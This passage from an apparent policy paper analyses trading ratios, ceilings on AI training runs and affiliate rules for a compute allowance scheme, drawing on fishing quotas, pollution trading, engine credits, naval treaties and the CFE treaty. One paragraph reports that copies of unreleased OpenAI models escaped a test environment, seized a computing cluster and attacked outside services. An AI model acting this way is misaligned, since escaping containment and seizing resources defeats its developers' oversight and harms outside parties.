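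σ²(*b* − *s*)/(2*b*²).

The charge is better if *s* is smaller than *b*, and the limit is better if *s* is larger. Greater uncertainty makes the choice between them matter more but doesn't change which is better.

A graded charge can beat both. If the authority charged 20 at a size of 50 and 3 more for each further unit, the developer would stop at 51 or 49, the best size in each case. A banded trading ratio is a rough version of this, but the authority can set the bands properly only if it knows how harm rises with size. Where harm rises almost vertically, the right charge does too, so it amounts to a ceiling.

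Abrupt jumps in ability seem to justify a ceiling only if the authority knows roughly where they occur. Suppose a jump that causes 100 units of harm is equally likely to occur at any run size between 40 and 60. Each extra unit of size in that range then adds 5 to the expected harm, so a flat charge is enough. A stronger argument for a ceiling is that value and harm may rise together. A developer may want an unusually large run because it has found a method that makes the model more capable, and a more capable model could do more damage. A charge would let the run grow in exactly those cases.

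Trading ratios are also an unreliable deterrent, because the surcharge they impose falls when allowances get cheaper. The buyer pays (*k* − 1)*p* per unit on top of the ordinary price. With a ratio of 1.5, this surcharge is 0.040 at a price of 0.08, but 0.029 at a price of 0.057, which was the price under the ceiling of 30 in the previous section. An authority that wanted a dependable deterrent could charge a fee in money instead.

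A ceiling seems better for single training runs, because mistakes there could be severe and hard to reverse. For total holdings, a graded trading ratio is easier to defend, because a company's power over its rivals probably increases gradually with its share of compute.

### Who benefits from cancelled allowances

If the authority retires the cancelled allowances, everyone who would have been harmed by the extra compute benefits. Sellers can lose even though allowances become scarcer, because the ratio also discourages the largest buyer. In the two-holder model, a ratio of 1.5 leaves both holders worse off than under free trade. The price falls from 0.10 to 0.08, the follower's revenue from 3.0 to 2.0, and the leader's net benefit from 27.56 to 27.10. The leader would much prefer a ceiling of 50, which would give it a net benefit of 27.91.

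Instead of retiring the allowances, the authority could give them to other holders. Suppose they go to the follower, which represents many small companies that each treat their share as a windfall. The total stays at 100, and the follower can sell the returned allowances again. With a ratio of 1.5, the leader's run is then 54.5 and the gain from trade is 1.79, about 93% of the gain under free trade. Most of the holders' loss under the ratio therefore comes from retiring allowances rather than from the obstacle to trade. However, returning them weakens the restraint on the leader and gives up the reduction in total compute.

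Whoever receives the allowances also gains a stake in the rule. Small companies would press for higher ratios on large buyers. An authority that funded itself by auctioning the allowances would earn more when large holders bought more, which might make it slower to object to their growth.

### Affiliates and rented compute

A holder can avoid a ratio based on holdings by splitting into several companies. In the banded example, a company with 20 units needs 35 allowances to reach 45. If it set up a subsidiary to buy 25 units, neither company would hold more than 30, and the group would reach 45 with 25 allowances. Splitting doesn't get a company around a run ceiling, but to apply a ratio, the authority has to decide which companies count as one holder.

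American rules on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, include a test for common ownership. According to Lexaris' *40 CFR Part 84*, a copy of the regulations, two companies are "commonly owned" if one person owns at least 30% of each, or if close relatives own a majority of each. Because the test is based on individuals' holdings, on its own it would not cover two subsidiaries of a listed company with thousands of small shareholders, which is a more likely arrangement among AI developers. It would also not cover a cloud company that owned a quarter of an AI laboratory and supplied all the laboratory's chips. A compute scheme would need a test of control that covered corporate parents, exclusive supply contracts and agreements to share models.

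If the ratio applies to whoever owns the chips, it will be too strict for some cloud providers and too lenient for some developers that rent from them. A provider with 60 units would face the top ratio even if it served sixty customers that use one unit each, while a developer could rent 25 units from each of two providers and use 50 without facing any ratio. The authority should therefore count compute as held by the company that directs the calculation. Cloud providers already know whom they bill, but a customer may be acting for somebody else, so providers would also have to find out who will own the resulting model.

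### Norway's deduction on merged fishing quotas

The Norwegian government has used a transfer discount in its coastal cod fishery, where each vessel has a quota. *Quota Consolidation in Norwegian Coastal Fisheries* (Abe, Nøstbakken and Wold, 2024) describes how, from 2004, owners of vessels at least 15 metres long could move a quota from one vessel to another in the same size group if they took the first vessel out of fishing and gave up 20% of the transferred quota. The government shared that 20% among the vessels remaining in the group. In 2007 it extended the scheme to vessels of 11 to 15 metres.

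A 20% deduction is equivalent to a trading ratio of 1.25, which was the same for every buyer. The rules also restricted transfers between regions, limited the quotas on any one vessel and let transferred quotas expire after 20 or 25 years. The government wanted fewer vessels but also wanted to protect jobs in coastal villages.

Abe and colleagues compared vessels that gained access to the scheme in 2004 with smaller ones that did not yet have access. By 2006, the scheme had made vessels at least 5 percentage points more likely to leave the fishery. Data up to 2017 show quotas becoming more concentrated in every size group above 11 metres. Vessels that already had large quotas and high earnings tended to acquire more quota.

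The deduction clearly did not stop consolidation, and the government didn't intend it to. It is harder to say how much the deduction slowed consolidation, because it applied to every transfer, so there is no comparison group. The two-holder model suggests a modest effect, with a ratio of 1.25 reducing the leader's run by a tenth.

The fishery also has a counterpart to rented compute. From 2010, owners of vessels under 11 metres, which had no access to the transfer scheme, could fish their quotas jointly. From 2011, an owner could do this with two of its own vessels, as long as both remained seaworthy. Owners could therefore combine quotas in practice without making a transfer subject to a deduction.

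Abe and colleagues cite the November 2020 regulation as current, but it is unclear whether the 20% deduction still applies in late 2026.

### Three allowances for one ton in American air-pollution trading

Under the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule (CSAPR), power plants in different American states trade allowances for pollutants that drift across state borders. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives each state an emissions budget plus a margin for ordinary variation, which together form its assurance level. EPA's *CSAPR Assurance Provision* explains that plants hand in one allowance for each ton up to that level and three for each ton above it.

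The plants responsible for the excess must surrender the extra allowances. The formula in EPA's *Fact Sheet Assurance Provisions* (2021) groups plants by their designated representative, the person who deals with the agency for them. Suppose a state's assurance level is 11,000 tons and its plants emit 11,500. Two groups exceed their shares of the level by 600 and 400 tons, while the rest stay below theirs. The first group is responsible for 600/1,000 of the state's 500-ton excess, or 300 tons. At two extra allowances per ton, it surrenders 600, and the second group surrenders 400.

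Plants gain by grouping together under the American formula, because spare room at one plant offsets an excess at another. If the ratio rose with a company's holdings, the company would gain by splitting up, so a compute authority that copied the American formula would still need its own rule on affiliates.

The ratio applies when plants hand in allowances, so it covers both free and purchased allowances. It jumps from 1 to 3 at a single level, which strongly deters a state's plants from exceeding that level, but they may still do so if they hand in the extra allowances. Plants learn only after the year ends whether their state exceeded the level. Companies buying compute would face the same uncertainty if their ratio depended on what other companies in their country did.

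EPA still described the three-for-one rule as part of the CSAPR programmes in September 2025. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the agency could not enforce the Good Neighbor Plan, a stricter 2023 addition to the system. EPA's *Interim Final Rule Responding to Stay Order for Good Neighbor Plan* (2024) temporarily revised the plan and some related trading rules. AP's *EPA plan would begin rolling back 'good neighbor' rule on downwind pollution* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the agency proposed to approve eight states' own ozone plans and said it would deal with the remaining states later. The outcome of these steps is uncertain.

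### The 5% offset on HFC allowances

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are powerful greenhouse gases, and a 2020 law requires the United States to phase them down by 85% by 2036. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2021) set up a fixed quantity of tradable allowances for companies that produce or import them. When one company transfers production or consumption allowances to another, the agency deducts an additional 5% from the seller's balance, according to J. J. Keller's *Transfers of allowances* (2024). A company that sells 100 allowances gives up 105. No other company receives the extra 5, so each trade slightly reduces the total that companies may produce or import.

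The HFC programme's offset on transfers is equivalent to a trading ratio of 1.05, whatever the size of the buyer. In the two-holder model, that ratio would cut the leader's run only from 60 to 58.6 and preserve 93% of the gain from trade. An offset this small works as a minor tax on trading that benefits the climate, and would do little to prevent concentration. The offset took effect in January 2022 and was still in the regulations in December 2024. The programme's rules remained in the federal code in September 2026, though the agency may have amended the percentage by then.

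### The draft American chip-export rule

None of these schemes has a ratio that rises with the size of the buyer. In March 2026, American officials considered something closer to that for AI chips. *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, describes a draft that would set stricter conditions for foreign buyers with larger installations.

| Size of installation | Conditions in the draft |
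|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | Possible exemption from a licence if the exporter monitors the chips and software keeps them from joining a larger cluster |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by American export officials as well |
| 200,000 or more | Possibly investment in American data centres, or security guarantees |

The software requirement was meant to stop buyers from getting around the lowest tier by buying many small batches and connecting them. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware* reports that the top tier covered clusters of 200,000 chips operated by a single company within one country. A company with 150,000 chips in each of two countries would apparently have stayed below that threshold, as would a developer that rented from several operators.

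The conditions also left room for bargaining. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, thought the rule could help prevent the diversion of chips to China, but worried that the government would use such broad licensing powers as leverage over allies. A published trading ratio leaves less room for bargaining, since every buyer can calculate what the next unit will cost. The Commerce Department confirmed that it was debating new rules but had not settled them, and it is unclear what happened to the draft after March.

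## Earlier schemes that put individual limits on top of a shared total

Unlike the draft chip-export rule, older schemes with a similar structure have a track record. Governments have often set a shared total and also limited each product, plant, owner or state within it. Aspelund (2025) describes limits on trading as common in permit markets for fish, wetlands, water and air pollution. Engine makers, power companies and Alaskan fishermen have bought and sold allowances under such limits. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and a 1990 treaty on armies in Europe let governments shift some of their entitlements without creating a market.

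### Emission credits for diesel engines

US rules for the diesel engines in tractors, excavators and generators let a manufacturer offset dirtier engines with cleaner ones. The manufacturer groups engines of similar design into families and declares a family emission limit for each. The federal regulation *What exhaust emission standards must my engines meet* (eCFR) requires each family to meet its declared limit in all required tests. A family with a limit below the general standard earns credits, and a family with a limit above it uses them. Manufacturers can average credits across their own families, save them or sell them to a competitor.

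The eCFR gives the credits in kilograms as

(*S* − *F*) × *N* × *P* × *L* / 1,000,

where *S* is the general standard and *F* the family's limit, both in grams per kilowatt-hour. *N* is the number of engines, *P* their average power in kilowatts and *L* their useful life in hours.

For engines of 130 to 560 kilowatts, the standard for nitrogen oxides is 0.40 grams per kilowatt-hour. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 engines of 200 kilowatts with a family limit of 0.80. Over a useful life of 8,000 hours, it needs 640,000 kilograms of credits to cover them. It could earn these by selling 2,000 engines of the same power with a limit of 0.20, or buy them. But the rules normally allow a family limit of at most 0.80 for this class, so the manufacturer could not sell the family at 0.90, however many credits it held.

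As an exception, a manufacturer may certify up to 5% of its American production in a power class under a looser cap, which for these engines is 3.8 grams. These engines still need credits, and one at 3.8 grams needs 8.5 times as many as one at 0.80. The exemption does limited harm because a small number of dirty engines add little to the total. A similar exemption for 5% of training runs could allow the runs that a ceiling is meant to prevent.

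The cap is fairly easy to enforce because a manufacturer needs a certificate before it can sell an engine family. Regulators can also test engines on the production line and in use. To allow for the difference between a laboratory and a building site, they let a family with a limit of 0.80 grams emit up to 1.2 grams in normal use. Test results can still be misleading. In 1998, seven makers of heavy-truck engines settled American government claims that their software controlled emissions in the standard test but not at steady highway speeds.

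The basic design has lasted. An earlier rule for nonroad engines, reprinted by J. J. Keller, also required a manufacturer's credits to balance and set an upper limit for each engine family. The current caps were still in the federal code in July 2026.

The harm from engines adds up, so a clean engine makes up for a dirty one, whereas a small, safe training run does nothing to offset a dangerous one. Regulators can also test a few engines and draw conclusions about thousands of identical ones, which they can't do with frontier-scale runs because no two are identical.

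### Sulphur allowances and local air-quality limits

Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990. It eventually capped sulphur dioxide from power plants at about 8.95 million tons a year, roughly half their 1980 emissions. Companies could buy, sell and save allowances, but the same statute still required each plant to meet its other obligations, including those under state plans for meeting national air-quality standards. If a state limited a plant to 10,000 tons and its owner bought allowances for 15,000, the plant could still emit only 10,000.

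Compliance was nearly complete. Monitors in the smokestacks measured emissions continuously, and a company without enough allowances had to pay a fine and give up some of the next year's allowances.

Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether trading moved pollution to the wrong places. Burtraw and Mansur (1999), in *Environmental Effects of SO₂ Trading and Banking*, used a computer model to predict that trading would slightly reduce harm to health nationwide. Ringquist (2011), in *Trading Equity for Efficiency in Environmental Protection?*, found that trading had not concentrated emissions in Black or Hispanic communities, though it had moved some towards places where many adults had little education.

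The least favourable result comes from Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits of the Acid Rain Program*. They compared actual emissions in 2002 with a case in which each generating unit emitted only what its own allowances covered. Harm to health was $2.1 billion higher with trading, because allowances had moved from plants west of the Mississippi to eastern plants with more people nearby. They estimated that trading saved about $240 million that year compared with a uniform emission standard. Because the two figures use different comparisons, subtracting one from the other doesn't give an exact net cost. But the gap is large, and it fits Muller and Mendelsohn's argument that one-for-one trading did not account for where the harm fell.

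The local limits did not prevent this because they mainly control the concentration of the gas near a plant, while much of the damage to health comes from fine particles that form from the gas and drift for hundreds of miles. A limit on single training runs could fail in the same way if better algorithms, or heavy use of compute after training, made permitted models more dangerous.

In 2008, a federal appeals court ruled against a successor programme, partly because unrestricted trading among states in the region did not guarantee that any particular state would cut the pollution it sent downwind. EPA's replacement included the three-for-one surrender rule.

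A power plant's size also limits how much coal it can burn, so its owner could not raise its emissions a hundredfold by buying a hundred times as many allowances. A developer with enough chips has no comparable physical limit on a single run.

### Halibut and sablefish quotas in Alaska

Before 1995, officials protected Alaska's halibut and sablefish by shortening the fishing season as more boats joined. Some halibut openings lasted only 24 hours. They then gave past participants tradable shares of the annual catch, with a separate total for each of eight halibut areas and six sablefish areas. Resources' *The Costs of Competing Goals in Fishery Management* explains that restrictions on trading these shares came from concern about fishing communities, including a fear that larger operators would buy out smaller ones.

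Federal rules limit an owner to about 0.5% of the halibut shares in the main fishing areas and 1% of the sablefish shares. They set similar caps on each vessel's catch. The rules also divide shares into classes by the type and length of vessel that may use them. Class A shares have the fewest restrictions, since companies can own and lease them and any vessel can use them. Owners of other classes generally have to be individuals who are on board during fishing.

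Recipients of small initial allocations got their shares as indivisible blocks. An owner may hold only a few blocks, and an owner with more than one block may not hold unblocked shares. The fishery council wanted these rules to guarantee a minimum number of boats.

Kroetz, Sanchirico and Lew (2015), in *Efficiency Costs of Social Objectives in Tradable Permit Programs*, estimated how much profit is lost because of the vessel classes and blocks. The price of a permanent share reflects the profit that buyers expect to make from it, so if a restricted share sells for less than an unrestricted one, the difference measures the lost profit. The researchers had data on 4,870 halibut sales and 2,160 sablefish sales. They based their main estimates on sales from 2000 to 2011 and adjusted for area, year and season.

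| Class of halibut shares | Vessels that may use them | Discount from class A, per pound | Further discount if blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Any | – | $3.31 |
| B | Over 60 feet, delivering to shore | $2.63 | $1.55 |
| C | 35 to 60 feet, delivering to shore | $3.04 | $2.19 |
| D | Up to 35 feet, delivering to shore | $5.24 | $2.54 |

Over the life of the programme, the restrictions reduced the value of the halibut fishery by $117 million to $121 million and that of the sablefish fishery by $39 million to $46 million, in 2012 dollars. These are ranges because the paper gives two slightly different sets of figures. In 2011, the losses came to 25% of the halibut fishery's resource rent (the income left after all costs, including a normal return on investment) and 9% of the sablefish fishery's. Using prices from 2000, they were 36% and 10%.

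The figures depend on the method. A seminar abstract for the same study, published by Resources for the Future, gave losses of 32% and 22%. Only 1% of the priced halibut sales involved class A shares, so the benchmark for unrestricted value comes from few sales. The method also assumes that the higher price of class A shares would hold if the authorities lifted the restrictions on all shares.

The pattern in the table is more informative for a run ceiling than the totals. Fishermen landed all class A halibut with the same type and length of vessel as class B, so the $2.63 discount on class B reflects the rules on leasing, company ownership and being on board rather than boat size. The price was only 41 cents lower for class C (medium-sized boats) than for class B (larger boats), and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no difference. For class D (small boats), it was $2.61 lower than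 for class B. A moderate size limit seems to have reduced the price little and a strict one a lot, as in the two-holder model.

The percentages themselves can't be applied to compute. They measure lost profit for a whole fishery, whereas the 21% in the two-holder model is the share of the gain from trading that remains under a ceiling.

The price differences also suggest that the vessel rules were hard to evade. If owners could secretly use class D shares on any boat, buyers would pay almost as much for them as for class A shares. The caps on ownership worked less well. It is harder to find out who really controls a share than to measure a boat, and Kroetz and colleagues left the caps out of their study because there was evidence that fishermen evaded them.

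California Sea Grant's *Efficiency Costs of Restrictions in Tradable Permit Programs* describes the restrictions as keeping more boats fishing but making the fishery somewhat less efficient. Ownership was still widely spread around 2011, when more than 2,600 people received halibut quota each year and more than 800 received sablefish quota, but the fleet still shrank after 1995. Kroetz and colleagues left it to future research to estimate how many boats and jobs the restrictions had preserved, so their figures cover the policy's cost but not its benefits.

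Whether one large boat or ten small ones catch a given tonnage makes little difference to fish stocks. The Alaskan limits protect a way of life, while a run ceiling would address a danger that depends on the size of the run. A fisherman who can't use a larger boat also loses only some efficiency, because a smaller boat can catch the same amount in more trips.

### The Washington and London naval treaties

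The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Treaty of 1922 to avoid a race to build battleships after the First World War. It limited each new battleship or battlecruiser to 35,000 tons and set a total tonnage of such ships for each navy. The American and British totals were 525,000 tons each, exactly enough for 15 ships of the maximum size. Japan's total was 315,000 tons, enough for nine, and France and Italy had 175,000 tons each, enough for five.

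Countries could not trade this tonnage. The treaty's signatories promised not to give, sell or transfer any warship to a foreign navy (National Library of New Zealand copy). A country that built fewer battleships than its total allowed could not earn money from the difference.

The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no total for cruisers. Navies responded by building many cruisers at those limits. *Warships After London*, a naval history published by Pen & Sword, refers to a competition in "treaty cruisers" during the 1920s, in which France and Japan tried to make up for having fewer battleships. Limiting the size of each training run without limiting total compute could similarly lead developers to do many runs at the limit.

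The London Treaty of 1930 closed this gap for the United States, Britain and Japan by adding totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It divided cruisers into a heavy class, with guns above 6.1 inches, and a light class. According to the text in the National Library of New Zealand, the United States planned fifteen heavy cruisers totalling 150,000 tons, an average of 10,000 tons each.

The treaty also let navies make small exchanges between classes of ship within their own fleets. A navy could shift tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, up to 10% of the total for the class that received it. Britain had 192,200 tons for light cruisers, so it could add 19,220 tons by giving up the same tonnage of destroyers. The United States was entitled to three more heavy cruisers and could exchange each for 15,166 tons of light cruisers. Since a heavy cruiser weighed up to 10,000 tons, the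 United States would gain about 1.5 tons of the less powerful type for each ton it gave up.

In disarmament talks in December 1930, Britain agreed that small navies, those of up to 100,000 tons in total, should be able to transfer tonnage freely between categories, according to the newspaper report *Naval Tonnage* (Papers Past). A compute agreement could likewise exempt small holders from restrictions meant for large ones.

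Designers looked for gaps in the definitions. The Washington limits covered aircraft carriers only above 10,000 tons, so Japan designed a smaller one, the *Ryūjō*. The London Treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, then extended the rules to carriers of 10,000 tons or less. Japan also built large light cruisers, the *Mogami* class, with 6.1-inch guns that it could later replace with 8-inch ones, and it replaced them after the treaties had lapsed.

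The treaties used a common measure of ship size, standard displacement, which excluded fuel and reserve water for the boilers. They did not provide for inspections. Several cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit, including Italy's *Zara* class, by more than a tenth in that case. The British discovered one of these violations by chance in 1936, when the ship needed repairs at Gibraltar. Still, most ships stayed close to the limit for more than a decade, and violations of a few hundred or a thousand tons had little effect on the balance between navies.

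The system ended because Japan no longer accepted a smaller total than Britain and the United States. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Treaty, and both treaties lapsed at the end of 1936. Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty that year, which kept limits on single ships but had no totals. It lowered the maximum for an aircraft carrier from 27,000 tons to 23,000, according to the text in the National Library of New Zealand. Members could exceed the limits if an outsider did, and in 1938 they raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons after Japan declined to say what it was building.

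Navies had a similar motive to exceed their limits as AI developers do, because a warship's value depended largely on what rivals had. But a cruiser took years to build and foreign observers could see the work, whereas a developer can complete a large training run in months inside an ordinary-looking data centre. Ship design also improved slowly. A 10,000-ton cruiser from 1936 was better than one from 1926, but not worth several of them. With algorithmic progress of 2.5 times a year, as assumed earlier, a training run at a fixed ceiling would improve far more over ten years.

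### The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe

In November 1990, the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty limiting the heavy weapons they kept between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Each alliance received the same total and divided it among its members. The treaty's "sufficiency rule" also capped how many weapons any one state could have. An American government analysis of the treaty, available as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article VI*, puts the cap at about a third of all the weapons in each category, except aircraft and helicopters, where it was closer to 38%.

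| Weapons | Both alliances | Each alliance | Any one state | Soviet Union, 1990 | Russia, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 40,000 | 20,000 | 13,300 | 13,150 | 6,400 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 60,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 11,480 |
| Artillery pieces | 40,000 | 20,000 | 13,700 | 13,175 | 6,415 |
| Combat aircraft | 13,600 | 6,800 | 5,150 | 5,150 | 3,450 |
| Attack helicopters | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 890 |

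The cap applied to everything a state held in a category, unlike a run ceiling, which applies to a single training run. A state could lower its own entitlement at any time. If its alliance had already divided up the whole total, it could raise its entitlement only if an ally gave up the same amount. It had to notify all the other parties 90 days in advance. Allies could not agree to raise a state's entitlement above the sufficiency limit.

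A state also couldn't automatically use an ally's unused entitlement. In an example from the Federation of American Scientists text, the United States is entitled to 1,000 tanks but has only 500 in place. Germany could not add 500 tanks of its own unless an ally formally reduced its entitlement. Each state was responsible only for its own limit, which made it clear who had broken the treaty.

The largest known reallocation followed the collapse of the Soviet Union. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreement on the Principles and Procedures for the Implementation of the Treaty* (1992), eight successor states divided the Soviet entitlement, and their tank shares total 13,150. Russia received 6,400 and Ukraine 4,080. Any of the eight could later increase its share only if all the interested parties consented. The division left Russia so far below the sufficiency limit that the limit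 no longer restricted any state.

*When the Past Meets the Future* (Zellner and Dunay, 1998) reports that NATO members divided their entitlements fairly easily, whereas the Warsaw Pact countries and later the Soviet successor states disputed theirs. When Eastern European countries prepared to join NATO, Russia demanded a sufficiency rule that would cap the holdings of each alliance as a whole. It argued in effect that a cap on each state means little if the states fight together. NATO refused because existing members would have had to give up weapons each time a new one joined, and proposed instead to let any two states exchange entitlements. Russia dropped its demand for alliance ceilings in July 1997. A compute authority that set a holding limit would face the same argument about affiliated companies.

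Governments had little use for more entitlements, because most had more than they needed. The Arms Control Association's *Endgame CFE Adaptation and OSCE Summit* (1999) reports that NATO and its three new members had entitlements for 89,026 weapons but held only 64,091. The association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* reports that states eliminated more than 52,000 weapons from 1992 to 2008, almost 18,000 more than the treaty required, and carried out about 6,000 inspections. In 1998, Zellner and Dunay gave a higher figure of 58,000 weapons eliminated.

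The parties still disputed which weapons counted. After signing, the Soviet Union claimed that weapons it had assigned to coastal defence and naval infantry fell outside the limits. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*, the treaty counted weapons in the area regardless of which organisation they belonged to, apart from listed exceptions. The successor states accepted separate limits for the disputed units, including a limit of 933 tanks. AI developers could similarly relabel part of a training run as research or customer service.

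The treaty also limited how many weapons Russia could station on its northern and southern flanks, but Russia missed the November 1995 deadline for meeting that limit. The following May, the parties agreed to raise its limit in the original flank zone from 4,360 weapons to 8,716 for three years and 7,900 after that. Russia exceeded the new limits too, although in 2002 it declared that it had met the flank limits in a later version of the treaty, and NATO accepted this. Inspections and data exchanges showed the excess but did not give other governments a way to make Russia withdraw its weapons.

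NATO governments refused to ratify the later version until Russia also withdrew forces from Georgia and Moldova. Russia complained that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia had joined NATO without any limits on their weapons, and stopped implementing the treaty in December 2007. Its withdrawal took effect on 7 November 2023, and NATO members announced the same day that they would suspend the treaty. Sullivan (2023) argued in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension* that it would be unacceptable for the allies to remain restricted when Russia was not.

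A tank can be counted as a tank wherever it is kept, but the same chips can serve customers in the morning and train a model in the afternoon. Governments gave up many tanks partly because unused tanks earn no money, whereas AI companies would probably use every allowance they could get.

### What made individual limits hold

| Scheme | What the individual limit measured | How officials checked it | What happened to it |
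|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel engines | Emissions per unit of energy | Approval before sale, then tests | Held, with an exemption for 5% of production |
| Sulphur dioxide | Pollution near each plant | Monitors in smokestacks and local permits | Held, but much of the harm occurred elsewhere |
| Alaskan fishing | Vessel class and each owner's share | Vessel and quota records | Vessel rules mostly worked; owners got around ownership caps |
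| Warships | Standard displacement | No inspections | Most ships stayed close to it until the treaties lapsed |
| European armies | Weapons per state, and in the flank zones | Inspections and exchanges of data | State limit held; Russia broke the flank limit |

Limits were easier to apply to things people could count without knowing the owner's intentions. Tanks and boats met that condition, but control of a fishing quota did not. FLOP fall in between, because an authority can count them once it has decided which computations belong to a run, just as navies could weigh a ship once they had agreed to leave out the fuel.

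Inspection helped most when officials could act before anyone used the product. An engine maker, for example, cannot sell an engine that fails to get a certificate. Inspectors in Europe, by contrast, could only report weapons that were already in place, and the parties then negotiated with Russia for years. This is a reason to require approval before a large training run starts, since a finished model is easy to copy and hard to take back.

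Limits on single units were also more useful when nobody gained much from having many units at the limit. In the 1920s, countries did gain from having many cruisers at the limit, so governments had to limit the total as well. The aggregate allowance would similarly limit total compute, but it would not help much if a developer could combine the results of many permitted runs into one much stronger model, for example by distillation. The limits on separate runs would then resemble caps on the individual members of an alliance.

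The cases suggest that how much holders want to exceed the limit also matters. NATO's members had thousands of entitlements to spare, while Russia wanted more forces on its flanks and Japan wanted a larger navy. A ceiling well below current frontier-scale runs would probably have a high shadow price and face pressure more like that from Japan than from NATO's members.

Five cases are too few to show which condition matters most, particularly since the treaties also depended on relations between governments. A run ceiling seems more like the naval limits than the engine caps, because it would restrict rivals who care about relative strength and would rely at first on what they declared. A compute treaty would need a rule for what happens when a member leaves. The 1936 naval treaty had one, but it raised the limit for everyone else.

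## Whether a run ceiling prevents concentration at the frontier

Under a run ceiling, all AI developers could carry out a run of the same size, but some could afford many more such runs than others, and the richest would still have the most compute for everything else. The Washington Treaty similarly set the same maximum battleship size for every navy but allowed Britain and the United States three times as many full-size battleships as France.

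Suppose again that the world total is 10²⁸ FLOP and the ceiling is 10²⁶. After trading, a leading company holds 6 × 10²⁷ and eight smaller companies hold 5 × 10²⁶ each. Each company puts a tenth of its compute into large training runs.

| | Leader | Each smaller company | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run without a ceiling | 6 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 12 |
| Largest run with the ceiling | 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2 |
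| Runs at the ceiling per year | 6 | 0 | – |
| Total compute | 6 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 12 |

A smaller company could match the leader's largest run by putting a fifth of its compute into training instead of a tenth, but the leader would still do six runs of that size for every one the smaller company did.

The ceiling directly limits only the size of the largest run. It can indirectly reduce a leader's total holdings, because a company that can't do a larger run has less reason to buy allowances. In the two-holder model, a ceiling of 30 cut the leader's holdings from 80 of the 100 allowances to 65. But when the leader wanted compute mainly for other purposes, it kept all 80.

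### Why equal runs might be enough

Someone who cares mainly about catastrophic accidents might accept this inequality. On this view, the danger comes from the most capable single model, and ten models of a familiar kind are much less worrying than one of a new kind. If several companies can train at the ceiling, no single company will have a model far beyond everyone else's. The leader may earn more money, but governments have other ways to deal with rich companies.

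Whether several companies can reach the ceiling depends on how high it is. On chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million, excluding allowances. A run at a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would cost about $1.4 million, which many universities could pay. A run at 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $1.4 billion.

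Leading companies spend far more than that. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the 2026 rate, Anthropic could pay for a 10²⁶ run with little more than a day's spending. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If both rates lasted three years, the ratio of Anthropic's spending to OpenAI's would rise 2.4-fold, so the ranking among the leaders could change quickly.

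Companies outside the leading laboratories could also rent enough chips to reach a moderate ceiling. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the five developers with the most compute had access to less than half of the world's AI compute. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the total, but their AI laboratories may have used only about half of that. Cloud customers and recommendation systems used much of the rest.

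The claim about danger is weaker, because a limit on the size of a training run does not limit how many copies of a model can run at once. In July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a test environment, take over one of the company's computing clusters and attack outside services, according to a report by the American think tank IFP. The models' abilities mattered, but so did the number of copies working at once.

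### Most laboratory compute goes elsewhere

Laboratories appear to use most of their compute for work other than final training runs, which weakens the argument for equal runs. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent around $7 billion on compute the year before, about $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on inference. Most of the research compute went to experiments and unreleased models, and only a minority went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5.

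The estimate covers one company in one year, and OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check it. Still, if this split is right, a run ceiling would directly restrict only a small part of a laboratory's spending, because most experiments would not count towards a run.

Total research compute also seems to track AI progress closely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates OpenAI's compute for training and experiments, excluding inference, over several years and compares it with the length of tasks AI models can complete. Both grew exponentially at nearly the same rate. The similar growth rates don't prove that research compute caused the progress, since many things in AI grew exponentially over the same period. The compute estimates also rely on guesses about which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them.

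GPT-5 is an example of a stronger model from a smaller run. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year. OpenAI had found that it could improve models with less compute by doing more reinforcement learning than by doing a larger pretraining run. A ceiling set between the two models' compute totals would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5, which was more capable on most tests.

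Epoch AI expected this dip to be temporary, because reinforcement learning would take a larger share of the total as developers scaled it up, and OpenAI was building much larger data centres. Run size therefore probably still matters, but the comparison shows that the developer with the largest run may not have the best model, particularly when developers have just found a new way to train.

### What a large holder can do with spare compute

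#### Better algorithms

A company that can't make its runs larger can do more experiments to make each run more efficient. In the example, the leader has twelve times as much compute for experiments as each smaller company. Suppose the leader's algorithms double in efficiency every nine months and that the rate of progress is proportional to research compute raised to a power β. If β is ¼, the leader progresses 1.9 times as fast as a smaller company. After three years, the leader's run at the ceiling is worth a smaller company's run 3.6 times as large. If β is ½, it is worth one 7.2 times as large.

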